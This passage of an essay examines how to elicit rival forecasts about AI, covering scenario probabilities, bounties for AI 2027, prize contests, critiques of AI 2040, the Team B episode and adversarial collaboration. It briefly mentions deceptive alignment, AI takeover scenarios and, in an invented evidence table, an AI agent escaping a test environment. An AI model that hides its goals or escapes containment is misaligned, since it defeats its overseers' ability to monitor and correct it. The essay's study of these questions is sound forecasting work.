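Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% isn't enough to correct them. In the table above, dividing everything by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% and the three catastrophes back to about 21%. That works because the forecaster split both sides into three futures. If only the catastrophes had been split, the total would be 110%, and rescaling would leave them at 27%. So an outcome split into more scenarios still gets more probability after rescaling. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, for instance, only one of the five scenarios assumes slow adoption from the outset, so a reader who gave each scenario a probability and then rescaled would probably give slow adoption too little.

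Hu and Simmons (2022) ran ten studies in which participants predicted the results of sports games or other participants' preferences. Asking participants to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes usually made them more overconfident in their predictions, which the researchers hadn't expected. Hu and Simmons think the exercise reinforced what people already believed.

It's safer to start with the broad question and work down. Participants first write down a probability for catastrophe, say 20%. They then divide the 20% among the detailed cases, perhaps 10%, 6% and 4%, so that adding a fourth case takes probability from the other three. They can change the 20% at the end if they can name what they learned. Each side should also have about the same number of detailed cases.

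Two alternatives per person is a reasonable number. Hirt and Markman's participants needed only one, and Sanna and colleagues found that ten did harm, but these experiments didn't test every number in between. At least one of the two should be a future the participant thinks has a real chance of happening, even if the rest of the group finds it boring.

People probably do better to write their own alternatives than only to read them. Hirt and Markman's participants corrected themselves by writing alternatives, while Kuhn and Sniezek's students became more confident after reading scenarios they were given. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

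Participants should write their scenarios before any briefing. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes lab and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduate students saw real but one-sided views of the business environment before a workshop. These views could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. An AI workshop that opens with a talk on the latest models, or on how few firms make money from them, would probably skew participants' scenarios too.

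## Open calls, bounties and prizes for rival scenarios

Finding disagreements this way requires people with opposed views to write scenarios. Workshop organisers can ask their participants, but anyone who wants scenarios from strangers, especially those who think the exercise is silly, has to offer them something, usually money. LessWrong's *Bounties (closed)* distinguishes bounties, which go to anyone who completes a stated task, from prizes, which go to the winner of a competition. Who replies depends on the sum, the wording of the task and who judges the results.

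### The offers that came with AI 2027

When it released AI 2027, the AI Futures Project announced a "bets and bounties" program with four offers. The last column below is a guess at who each offer would attract.

| Task | Payment | Likely takers |
|---|---|---|
| Find an error | $100 | Careful readers of any opinion |
| Change the authors' minds on an important forecast, enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 | People who share enough of the authors' assumptions to argue from them |
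| Disagree about a forecast | A bet | People who expect a clear result soon |
| Write a high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 | People who already like writing scenarios |

The AI Futures Project itself decided who had earned a bounty, and it is harder to judge whether a criticism should change someone's mind than whether it corrects a wrong number. Peter Johnson, a reader, objected that the project's timelines forecast depended on a trend that accelerates so sharply that it would reach AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The project admitted that it had built the trend into its model in a quick and dirty way, and agreed to be clearer about how much the trend mattered, but said that a separate forecast had done more to shape its views. Johnson had found a real weakness but didn't change the project's conclusion, and it's hard to say whether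 that deserves $100, $250 or nothing.

The $2,500 bounty is small for the work involved. Kokotajlo spent roughly 170 hours on his 2021 scenario, working half-time for about two months. At that pace the bounty pays about $15 an hour, and only if the authors like the result. It could encourage somebody who already wanted to write a scenario, but it would hardly persuade a busy economist to start one.

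The AI Futures Project also named three scenarios as good enough to earn the money: "AI and Leviathan", "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" and "A History of The Future". All three came out before AI 2027, so none responds to it. In all three, AI upends society, and none describes the slow spread of ordinary tools that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A skeptic could reasonably conclude from these examples that the project wanted another story like its own.

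The project got some outside criticism before publication. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and those who agreed to be named include Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of language models, but not Narayanan or Kapoor. Reviewing a draft contributes less than writing a rival scenario, because reviewers can only react to events someone else chose.

It isn't publicly clear whether anyone received any of the money, or who did. In its first review of reactions, written a few weeks after publication, the project welcomed Yitzi's alternative timeline as just what it had hoped for but didn't say whether Yitzi had earned the $2,500. AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* (2025) lists the posts that followed, and none of their titles announces a payment. The project may have paid people privately, since a $100 payment for a typo wouldn't merit a blog post. But a public list of payments and reasons would have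 shown other critics which arguments the project found persuasive.

### Two bets

By the time of that review, the project had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet that AI systems would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The loser pays $100, and Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. Because the stakes are equal, the bet makes sense for Basch if he thinks the milestone is less than 50% likely to be reached by then, and for the project if it thinks the chance is higher than that.

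Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if AI 2027 has done as well by April 2028. The bet favors him only if AI 2027 has less than about an 11% chance of matching the older scenario. Even so, the team member who wrote the review called the odds "criminal" and said the bet amounted to giving money away to Kulveit. So the bet exposed a disagreement between Kokotajlo and at least one colleague over how much to trust a detailed scenario.

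It is less informative about the dispute with skeptics, because Kulveit worries about AI too. It will also be awkward to settle. The judges will be drawn from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed AI 2027 before publication, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the top three AI systems at the time. They will have to score two long stories, and there is no agreed score for the older one. Alexander praised it in Astral Codex Ten but listed events it had dated years too late and a wave of AI propaganda that it had wrongly predicted. Kokotajlo has since assessed it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

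Most of the other offers were bets on the date of the intelligence explosion, and the authors complained that they could take that bet only so many times before it got boring. Bets are a limited way to find cruxes because people bet on whatever they are surest about and can check soon, which for skeptics of AI 2027 was the date. One skeptic might doubt that there will be enough chips, another might think research needs slow experiments, and a third might expect investors to lose patience. All three would place the same bet, so the authors would learn almost nothing about their reasons.

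The authors preferred bets on what would follow an explosion in 2027 or 2028. People who don't expect one have little reason to accept, since they think the bet will almost certainly be called off. The authors would have heard more from these people by also offering bets on what the world will look like if no explosion has happened by the end of 2028.

### What the sponsor asks for

Other organisations have spent far more on visions and arguments about AI. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest, in which people invent a coherent future world and describe how it came about. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, ran an essay contest that it called the spiritual successor to a competition by the Future Fund, another philanthropic organisation (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program held a worldbuilding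 challenge in 2026. The table also lists a second Future of Life Institute contest, described in *Superintelligence Imagined* (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

| Sponsor and year | Money | What entrants made | Who judged | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | $100,000 or more | A good world with AGI in 2045 | The institute announced the finalists and winners | 144 entries, 20 finalists |
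| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 | An essay on when AGI will come or how dangerous it will be | The sponsor's panel | 135 entries, six winners |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | $70,000 | Creative work on the risks of superintelligence | Nine judges | Over 180 entries, six winners |
| Existential Hope, 2026 | Cash prizes | An original world, judged partly on imagination | The program's own team | Winners due in mid-July |

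Prize money seems to have had little effect on the number of entries. The contest with the largest prize drew the fewest, though essays about probabilities and videos about superintelligence suit different kinds of people. The brief affected what people wrote much more than the money did.

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition* required entrants to describe a 2045 in which AGI has existed for at least five years, the great powers keep an uneasy balance, there has been no major war or global catastrophe, and the future looks bright. Anna Yelizarova of the institute says in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) that it wasn't trying to "push utopia", only to show futures that weren't dystopian, which is a sensible aim if most films about AI end badly. But Narayanan and Kapoor would have had to assume that AGI arrives by 2040, and MIRI would have had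 to assume that it goes well, so neither could have entered a scenario they believe.

It also means that readers can't infer the entrants' beliefs from their entries. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a joint team from two research centres won second prize with this kind of optimistic world. One of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, studies how humanity might end. Two years later the same sponsor asked for entries about the dangers of superintelligence, and entrants wrote about those instead.

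The 2022 contest had a rule worth copying, which required entrants to supply a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045. Because the timelines all started in the same year and ended with roughly the same outcome, readers could compare what each team thought a good outcome required. The timelines didn't show whether any team considered that outcome likely.

The Existential Hope challenges also select for hope, and an earlier one selected for a particular kind of enthusiast because it was part of an online worldbuilding course, with sessions by speakers such as Allison Duettmann, the Foresight Institute's president. According to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, the winning world uses AI-powered prediction markets to help people think together. People who expect such markets to remain a niche hobby were unlikely to take the course.

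Some contests go as far as paying people to agree, which is a reasonable way to spread an essay but useless for finding its opponents. One contest with over $100,000 in prizes required entrants to explain how their work engaged with the core ideas of *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AGI. Entrants could apply for another $500 to distribute their work.

Open Philanthropy's contest did better because it asked for considerations that could change its own views on AI timelines and risk. Most of the second and third prizes went to essays that argued for less worry. One put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while hiding other goals, at under 1% by default. Another argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and a third argued that average risk estimates hide how many possible worlds have a low risk. Open Philanthropy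 said its judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries and sometimes rewarded a crisp argument without finding the whole essay compelling.

These essays are more useful for finding cruxes than most invented worlds, since each one names a single assumption and attacks it. But according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the organisers set no word limit but considered essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with, which discourages anyone who would need a whole story to make their case. The winners also mostly wrote in the vocabulary of AI safety, which a historian of technology who finds it misguided would have had to learn first.

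Larger prizes can strengthen the incentive to write for the judges. The Future Fund (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, with the largest sums for the largest changes in its probabilities. With that much money at stake, a writer's best strategy is to study the judges and make the argument most likely to persuade them, even if a different argument persuaded the writer. A crux that the judges find boring earns nothing. Bigger prizes do attract people who couldn't otherwise spend the time on it, and organizers can keep that advantage by paying for the work rather than for how persuasive it is.

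### The critic who came with AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project did something close to this for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommended plan for delaying superintelligence. The project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the US–China deal in the story. Alexander, who helped write it, explains the story's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US makes only good choices, by assumption, while every other country reacts believably. The US and China each move nearly all their AI chips into data centres the other can inspect. They let AI improve until it matches the best human experts, pause there to work on alignment, and hand AIs control of matters like nuclear weapons around 2040.

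Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worked part-time for the project for about a year, mostly criticising drafts of Plan A. The team acted on some of his criticisms and asked him to publish the rest at the launch. They paid him to write the critique but didn't review it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses Ngo's critique, "Selective Optimism", along with dozens of other reactions.

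Ngo's main complaint about optimistic forecasts is that they mix what the authors want with what the authors think they can get. The authors might have AIs take over in 2040 because that is the best future they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. He wants a much slower handover, and points out that in the story people begin to trust AIs only a year before it happens. He had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would mock a scenario without dates, but he reports that many readers also had trouble telling hopes from expectations. Alexander unintentionally supports Ngo when he says that the AIs begin their intelligence explosion so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that they should wait until 2100 if they need to.

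Ngo also rejects the idea that the US and China are bound to race. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks frightened leaders will slow down for domestic reasons. He also thinks that assuming a race could help cause one, and that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of each country's existing domestic regulation.

Finally, he thinks the authors too easily accept a very fast rise in AI capabilities. AI systems have improved enormously on tests but have changed the world much less than their scores would suggest. He expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now. That would be an extremely rapid change by historical standards, but nothing like the sudden jump to dominance that Plan A is meant to prevent.

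The dispute over racing comes closest to being a crux. If leaders in both countries were already slowing down for domestic reasons, there would be less need for a treaty that assumes total distrust. The complaint about hopes and expectations isn't a crux, since both sides could settle it by labelling the text better. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says its authors wish they had done better there and wrote a separate list of assumptions to help.

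The disagreement about speed is probably the deepest, because Ngo thinks it explains why the authors gave his other points too little weight. He says he doesn't know exactly where the crux lies, but offers three guesses. Large AI models may rely on memorisation and generalise less than their scores suggest. A few slow steps may hold up the use of AI in the economy. Or many clever AIs may fail to build on one another's work, as he thinks generations of clever psychologists have failed to do. Kokotajlo replied that AI is already speeding up AI research inside the companies, which he considers probably the most important real-world effect. So they disagree partly about which effects to count, and they could have discovered this before publication if someone had asked Ngo what evidence he would accept.

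Ngo, who criticized the plan, takes superintelligence seriously and had also reviewed AI 2027. People who shared fewer of the plan's assumptions found it harder to engage with. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, said the plan seemed so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the two sides disagreed about how fast AI will progress and how much it will matter. He would side with the plan's critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz agrees with him about the core of the dispute but doubts that anyone would honour such a deal.

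Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, denies that this is the crux. He says his objection is about whether AI's capabilities have to arrive as a single entity with drives of its own, not about how capable AI becomes. The authors answer that their scenario contains many AIs with different goals, and that they can't tell how his view differs from theirs. Their reply begins with six passages where they think he misrepresented the plan, so much of the exchange is about what they had proposed.

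Krier also dislikes the scenario format because it fixes assumptions early, and critics then have to argue within them. The authors mostly respond to critics by asking for something better. Alexander wants readers to judge every politician's proposal by whether it leads somewhere as good as Plan A. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* reports that the plan's postscript tells critics to compare it with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". That is fair to critics who have a rival plan, but Krier thinks societies should muddle through by trial and error, so he has no 15-year plan to submit. His expectations for the next few years could still be written down and compared.

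### A call that opponents would answer

A sponsor who wants real opponents, not just good writers, could use the following terms:

- Invite named people from each camp and pay every one of them the same fee, whatever the judges think of the result. At 170 hours of work, $10,000 comes to about $59 an hour, and Open Philanthropy's $225,000 would have covered 22 people.
- Fix the years and about ten indicators, such as unemployment and the share of AI research that AI does, and leave the outcome open. Nobody should have to assume that AGI arrives or that things go well.
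- Accept other forms from people who distrust scenarios, such as a marked-up copy of the rival story or a dated list of what they expect.
- Ask every entrant for the earliest event in the rival story that they reject, and for the evidence that would change their mind about it.
- Let each side correct the other's summary of its views before anything goes public.
- If there is a prize on top of the fees, draw half the judges from each camp and require votes from both.
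- Publish the entries, the replies and the payments on the same day, along with the number of people who declined. If most of the refusals come from one camp, the sponsor should ask those people what terms they would have accepted.

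## Assigned opposition in intelligence analysis

Prizes attract people who already want to argue, but governments can order someone to write the opposing case, as intelligence agencies have done for decades. Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent unit for this after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The most famous American attempt came in 1976, and AI scenario writers could easily repeat its mistakes.

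### Team A and Team B

In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces each year. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates were too mild, with some reason. Raymond Garthoff recalls in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, that in 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually expected more than the other agencies, had predicted no more than 900.

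The board wanted outsiders to study the same secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), board members then took an active part in choosing the outsiders, who became known as Team B. Two of Team B's three panels studied missile accuracy and air defence, and the third studied what Soviet leaders wanted. Team A was the agencies' own analysts, who had already started on that year's estimate.

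Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the third panel, which had 12 weeks to do its work. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that he opened by handing out a letter on the purpose of the experiment from Robert Galvin, one of three board members who had evaluated the official estimates for the board. The panel's report, declassified as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought. It also says the organisers had "deliberately selected" people known to take a more sombre view.

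The panel could therefore conclude either that the Soviet Union was more dangerous than the agencies believed or that nobody could make a good case for this. It was not told to consider whether the agencies were already too alarmed.

Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted world dominance, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose a threat that would peak between about 1980 and 1983. It accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like American ones.

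Team A had no single view to set against Team B's. The main text of its estimate said that the Soviet Union was trying to build forces that would leave it better off than the US after a nuclear war, but did not say whether this aim was realistic. The State Department dissented because it doubted that Soviet leaders saw winning such a war as a practical aim, and the military intelligence services dissented because they thought Soviet leaders did. The exercise reduced this disagreement, which the agencies had already written down, to a contest between two teams.

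### Picking a side

The Senate committee approved of asking outsiders to criticise the estimates, but thought the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also found that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents, and that Pipes's panel had spent much of its effort on old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the new one. Somebody had also leaked a garbled version to the press, the committee found. The two technical panels did better, with a real exchange of views between the sides.

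The committee's members disagreed about what this meant. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why earlier estimates had been too low would naturally consist of people who had thought them too low. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

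Moynihan's defence is reasonable if the aim is to make the strongest case for one view. But readers may take the result as a test of that view. If a panel of pessimists produces a pessimistic report, we learn how good the pessimistic case is, but almost nothing about whether a neutral panel would have agreed.

Senator Malcolm Wallop had a different objection. The committee had refused to judge which team was right, and he thought nobody could assess the quality of their arguments without doing so. Pipes (1986) made the same complaint about the press in *Team B*. He found plenty of speculation about his motives but no article on whether his main conclusion was true. His criticism was fair, though outsiders who hadn't seen the secret evidence could hardly have settled the question. Later evidence makes it possible to check at least the panel's more specific claims.

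| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 by then |
| SS-16 mobile missiles | The programme would continue apace | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold it back | Leaders had just cut back its rate, and did not raise it for nine years |
| Detecting submarines without sound | Might already have working systems | No such threat appeared |

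The "what happened" column comes from Garthoff, who concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He wasn't neutral, since he had worked for the CIA and on arms talks with the Soviet Union, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his politics. The forecast was closer than the table suggests, because The Space Review puts total production of the Backfire at almost 500, but Team B's date was too early. Team B argued that by early 1984 the Soviet Union would have more bombers than it needed for targets in Europe and China, which implied that some were for attacking the US. Scenario writers should make claims like this one, with a number, a date and a conclusion that depends on them.

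The agencies were already overestimating the accuracy of new Soviet missiles before Team B, and they overestimated it further after Team B's challenge. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. The agencies put this figure at about 470 metres before Team B and generally assumed about 400 afterward. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that the real figure was 650 to 700 metres.

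How much Team B contributed to this is unclear, since Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence rather than the panel's arguments. But the accuracy panel was one of the two the Senate committee had praised for constructive discussions. Even a polite, well-informed exchange can make an estimate worse if everyone in it is worried about the same kind of mistake.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig cites testimony from senior Soviet officers that they did not seek the ability to win by striking first, and Garthoff thinks the question can't be fully settled even now. Americans also continue to argue about it. The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the faults Team B found still damage American assessments. Mirror-imaging is a real fault, but people can correctly identify their opponents' errors and still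 reach the wrong conclusion.

Garthoff thinks the agencies needed a more imaginative "Team C". Ten years after Pipes's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament, which neither team had described as a possible future.

### Procedures to borrow

Intelligence agencies have since turned assigned opposition into routine techniques, which the US government collected in a manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). Devil's advocacy is the simplest. One person argues against the group's conclusion, whether or not they believe it's wrong:

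1. Write down the conclusion and the assumptions it needs.
2. Choose the assumption that looks easiest to attack, including ones nobody has stated.
3. Check the evidence for it, looking for errors, gaps and deliberate deception.
4. Build the strongest case for the opposite conclusion.
5. Present that case to the group, which either changes its conclusion or writes down why it hasn't.

If a scenario has AI spreading slowly because firms need years to reorganise, the devil's advocate might challenge that assumption by looking for industries that changed within months.

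"What if" analysis starts from an outcome that most of the group thinks unlikely:

1. Assume the outcome has happened. For example, it is 2035, AI does nearly all AI research, and unemployment is 4%.
2. Choose an event that could have set it off.
3. Work backwards and state what had to happen at each stage.
4. Find a second path to the same outcome.
5. List early signs of each path that people could observe.

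This postpones the argument about how likely the outcome is, which helps when a group keeps getting stuck on it. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so participants should write down their probabilities before they begin.

Alternative futures analysis is mostly the two-by-two grid that business planners use. The intelligence version puts more weight on a final step, in which the group lists signposts for each story so that analysts can later see which one is unfolding.

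The fourth technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, is the most useful for comparing finished scenarios. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it because analysts tend to pick the explanation they like and collect evidence that fits. He pointed out that a fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. His method, slightly condensed, is:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, with help from people who disagree.
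2. List the evidence, including things you would expect to see but haven't.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Work along one row at a time, marking whether that piece of evidence is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.
4. Drop the rows that don't help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Count the inconsistencies. The hypothesis with the fewest has survived best.
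6. Check whether the result depends on one or two rows that could be mistaken.
7. Report how all the hypotheses did, and which future observations would change the ranking.

### Three futures and five observations

Suppose that at the end of 2030 a group compares the three futures suggested earlier for the AI 2027 dispute: automated AI research brings fast change, meets slow institutions, or stalls. The group has five observations, invented for this example.

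| Observation | Fast change | Slow institutions | Stalled research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spent more on data centres than in 2029 | C | C | C |
| An AI agent escaped from a test environment | C | C | C |
| AI completes month-long research projects without help | C | C | I |
| Under a tenth of hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor | I | C | C |
| Productivity has grown no faster than in the 2010s | I | C | C |
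| **Inconsistencies** | **2** | **0** | **1** |

The evidence in the first two rows would make the biggest headlines, but it doesn't help the group choose between the three futures. If the group counted consistent evidence instead, the scores would be 3, 5 and 4. Ten more rows like the first would raise them to 13, 15 and 14, and supporters of each future would feel that events were proving them right.

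Evidence doesn't help a reader choose between futures if it is equally likely in all of them. Suppose a reader gives the three futures probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If higher spending on data centres was 90% likely in each, learning about it doesn't change those probabilities. If the month-long research projects were 80% likely in the first two futures and 10% likely in the third, learning about them changes the probabilities to about 27%, 68% and 5%.

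The letters are cruder than probabilities. A reader might think the escape was 90% likely in the first two futures but only 45% likely if research had stalled. All three cells would still get a C, yet the escape should lower that reader's probability for stalled research from 30% to about 18%. So a row of Cs is uninformative only if the observation was equally likely in every future. The last two rows both measure slow adoption, so counting them separately probably exaggerates the case against fast change.

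The second and third futures differ only in the research row. If the group had misjudged what those AI systems could do, the two would be tied, so this is the row to investigate first.

Opponents should fill in the table separately, because the cells they mark differently are good candidates for cruxes. A believer in fast change might mark the productivity row C, arguing that the effect would not show up in the statistics by 2030. The two sides would then agree about the facts of 2030 but disagree about what the fast scenario had predicted.

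Team B's argument about submarines is an example of the reasoning the method is meant to prevent. The panel knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on new ways of detecting submarines, and found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one in secret. But seeing nothing is at least as likely if there is no system as if there is a hidden one, so it could not make a hidden system more probable. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden system, and a 70% chance that spies would miss it, should have lowered the 30% to about 23% after seeing nothing.

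### What the tests found

Agencies adopted these techniques long before anybody tested them much. In a RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) wrote that the agencies did not systematically check whether the techniques worked. As a first attempt at such a check, the three researchers reviewed a limited number of intelligence publications. Those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. This suggests the techniques may help people consider more futures, but it isn't evidence that they improve forecasts, and the analysts who chose to use them may have been more thorough anyway.

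Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a stricter test of the analysis of competing hypotheses. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work however they liked on a problem where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts wrote down their reasoning, and those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate.

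In a related study of accuracy, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Both groups also showed the unpacking effect. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, helped far more than the method did and cut the average error by 61%.

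These results suggest that the table can help a group notice which observations separate its scenarios, but that the group shouldn't turn the count of inconsistencies into a probability. Participants should estimate probabilities separately and average them. The results may not carry over to a group arguing about AI, because the analysts' problem had a known answer and a fixed list of hypotheses, and the group has neither.

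In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups generally made better decisions when they received a critique of an expert recommendation along with the recommendation itself, a method called devil's advocacy. He did not find the same clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which someone draws up a second plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. This is a little discouraging for paired scenarios, which look more like dialectical inquiry. But the experiments measured how well people made decisions, not how well they found the source of a disagreement, and a second plan may still be better for that.

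In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Brown and Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Group members knew that the first kind believed the position they argued and that the second did not, but they did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter improved the group's thinking more than any of the advocates did. Playing a role therefore seems to make even an advocate who holds the view less effective.

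In a second experiment that year, by Nemeth and other colleagues, people discussed a personal injury case. A devil's advocate led them to think of more arguments for what they already believed. This is a problem if the advocate is meant to open people's minds, because the group can come away feeling that it has dealt with the objections. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that, in groups making a business decision, real disagreement did more than an assigned advocate to stop the groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

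Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible. Schwenk mostly compared having a critic with having none, while Nemeth compared critics who believed their objections with critics who didn't. Together, their results suggest that an assigned critic is usually better than none and that a sincere one is better still. All of these experiments were short, and none asked people to forecast events decades away.

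### When an assigned critic is enough

An assigned critic is good enough for improving a draft. Somebody who believes every word of a scenario can still find missing steps, characters who behave stupidly and arithmetic mistakes, such as electricity figures that don't add up. Organisers should give the job to a different person each time, so that people don't come to expect objections from one colleague. They should also ask for a written answer to each objection, because a group that only has to listen may end up more confident than before.

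An assigned critic can't show where two camps disagree. Someone playing a skeptic has to guess what would change a skeptic's mind, and will probably choose the objection their own side knows best, which skeptics may have given up years ago. Only a sincere opponent can say what would change their mind, or whether they accept the rival scenario as an account of their own view.

Team B's members believed what they wrote, but the exercise still failed because one side chose them and gave them a leading question. An AI group could make the same mistake by asking people who think AI 2027's timeline is too slow whether the scenario underestimates the danger. It would be safer to let each camp choose its own representatives and to ask them whether the estimate is wrong and, if so, in which direction. The representatives should be equally experienced and include at least one person who expects a future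 that neither camp has written about.

Opposition is also more useful on some questions than others. Analysts could argue usefully about missile accuracy because they agreed on what they were measuring, even though they all got it wrong. They had no agreed measure of what Soviet leaders wanted, and each side could interpret almost any weapon as support for its own view. Disputes about what an AI system "really wants" could easily have the same problem, so sincere opponents, including those who agree to write a joint account, should first write down what each expects to see by a given date if they are right.

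## Skeptics and concerned forecasters working together

Scientists have a procedure in which opponents write down such expectations together. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study jointly instead of attacking each other's studies afterwards. It usually has four steps:

1. Each side describes the other's view, and revises the description until the other side accepts it.
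2. Before seeing any results, both sides agree which findings would move each of them, and in which direction.
3. They run the study together, and a neutral umpire settles arguments about the method.
4. They publish a joint paper that includes whatever they still disagree about.

### Kahneman, Hertwig and an umpire

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who studied goal setting, worked in roughly this way in the 1980s. They had reached different conclusions about whether it matters if people help set their own goals, and four joint experiments explained why. Kahneman didn't know about their work when he developed a similar procedure about ten years later. He may have been the first to call it adversarial collaboration.

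Daniel Kahneman tried adversarial collaboration on the Linda problem, in which people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig shared his colleague Gigerenzer's view that this mistake disappears when people count cases. He also thought that some people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group. Kahneman expected the mistake to survive. The psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as umpire, and the three published their experiments in 2001. Kahneman and Hertwig had agreed on the tests, but neither gave up his main claim.

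That is a typical result. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third said that somebody had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch, Tetlock and Clark know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

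Even so, 27 of the 29 respondents would do it again, and most thought the joint paper was better than their usual work. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The umpires' accounts are useful to anyone organising an exchange of scenarios. Umpires paused heated meetings and negotiated with each side in separate emails, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

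Cory Clark, one of the three researchers, argues in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022) that without adversarial collaboration, scientists "die convinced of their own accuracy". Such collaboration seems to make people describe their disagreement more precisely, even when they keep their opinions.

### The tournament of 2022

Unlike Kahneman and Hertwig, people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't test the question with an experiment. They can only compare forecasts and arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that Philip Tetlock works with, has tried this twice.

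The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. FRI gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to share persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups often agreed about the next few years, but neither persuaded the other much about the rest of the century.

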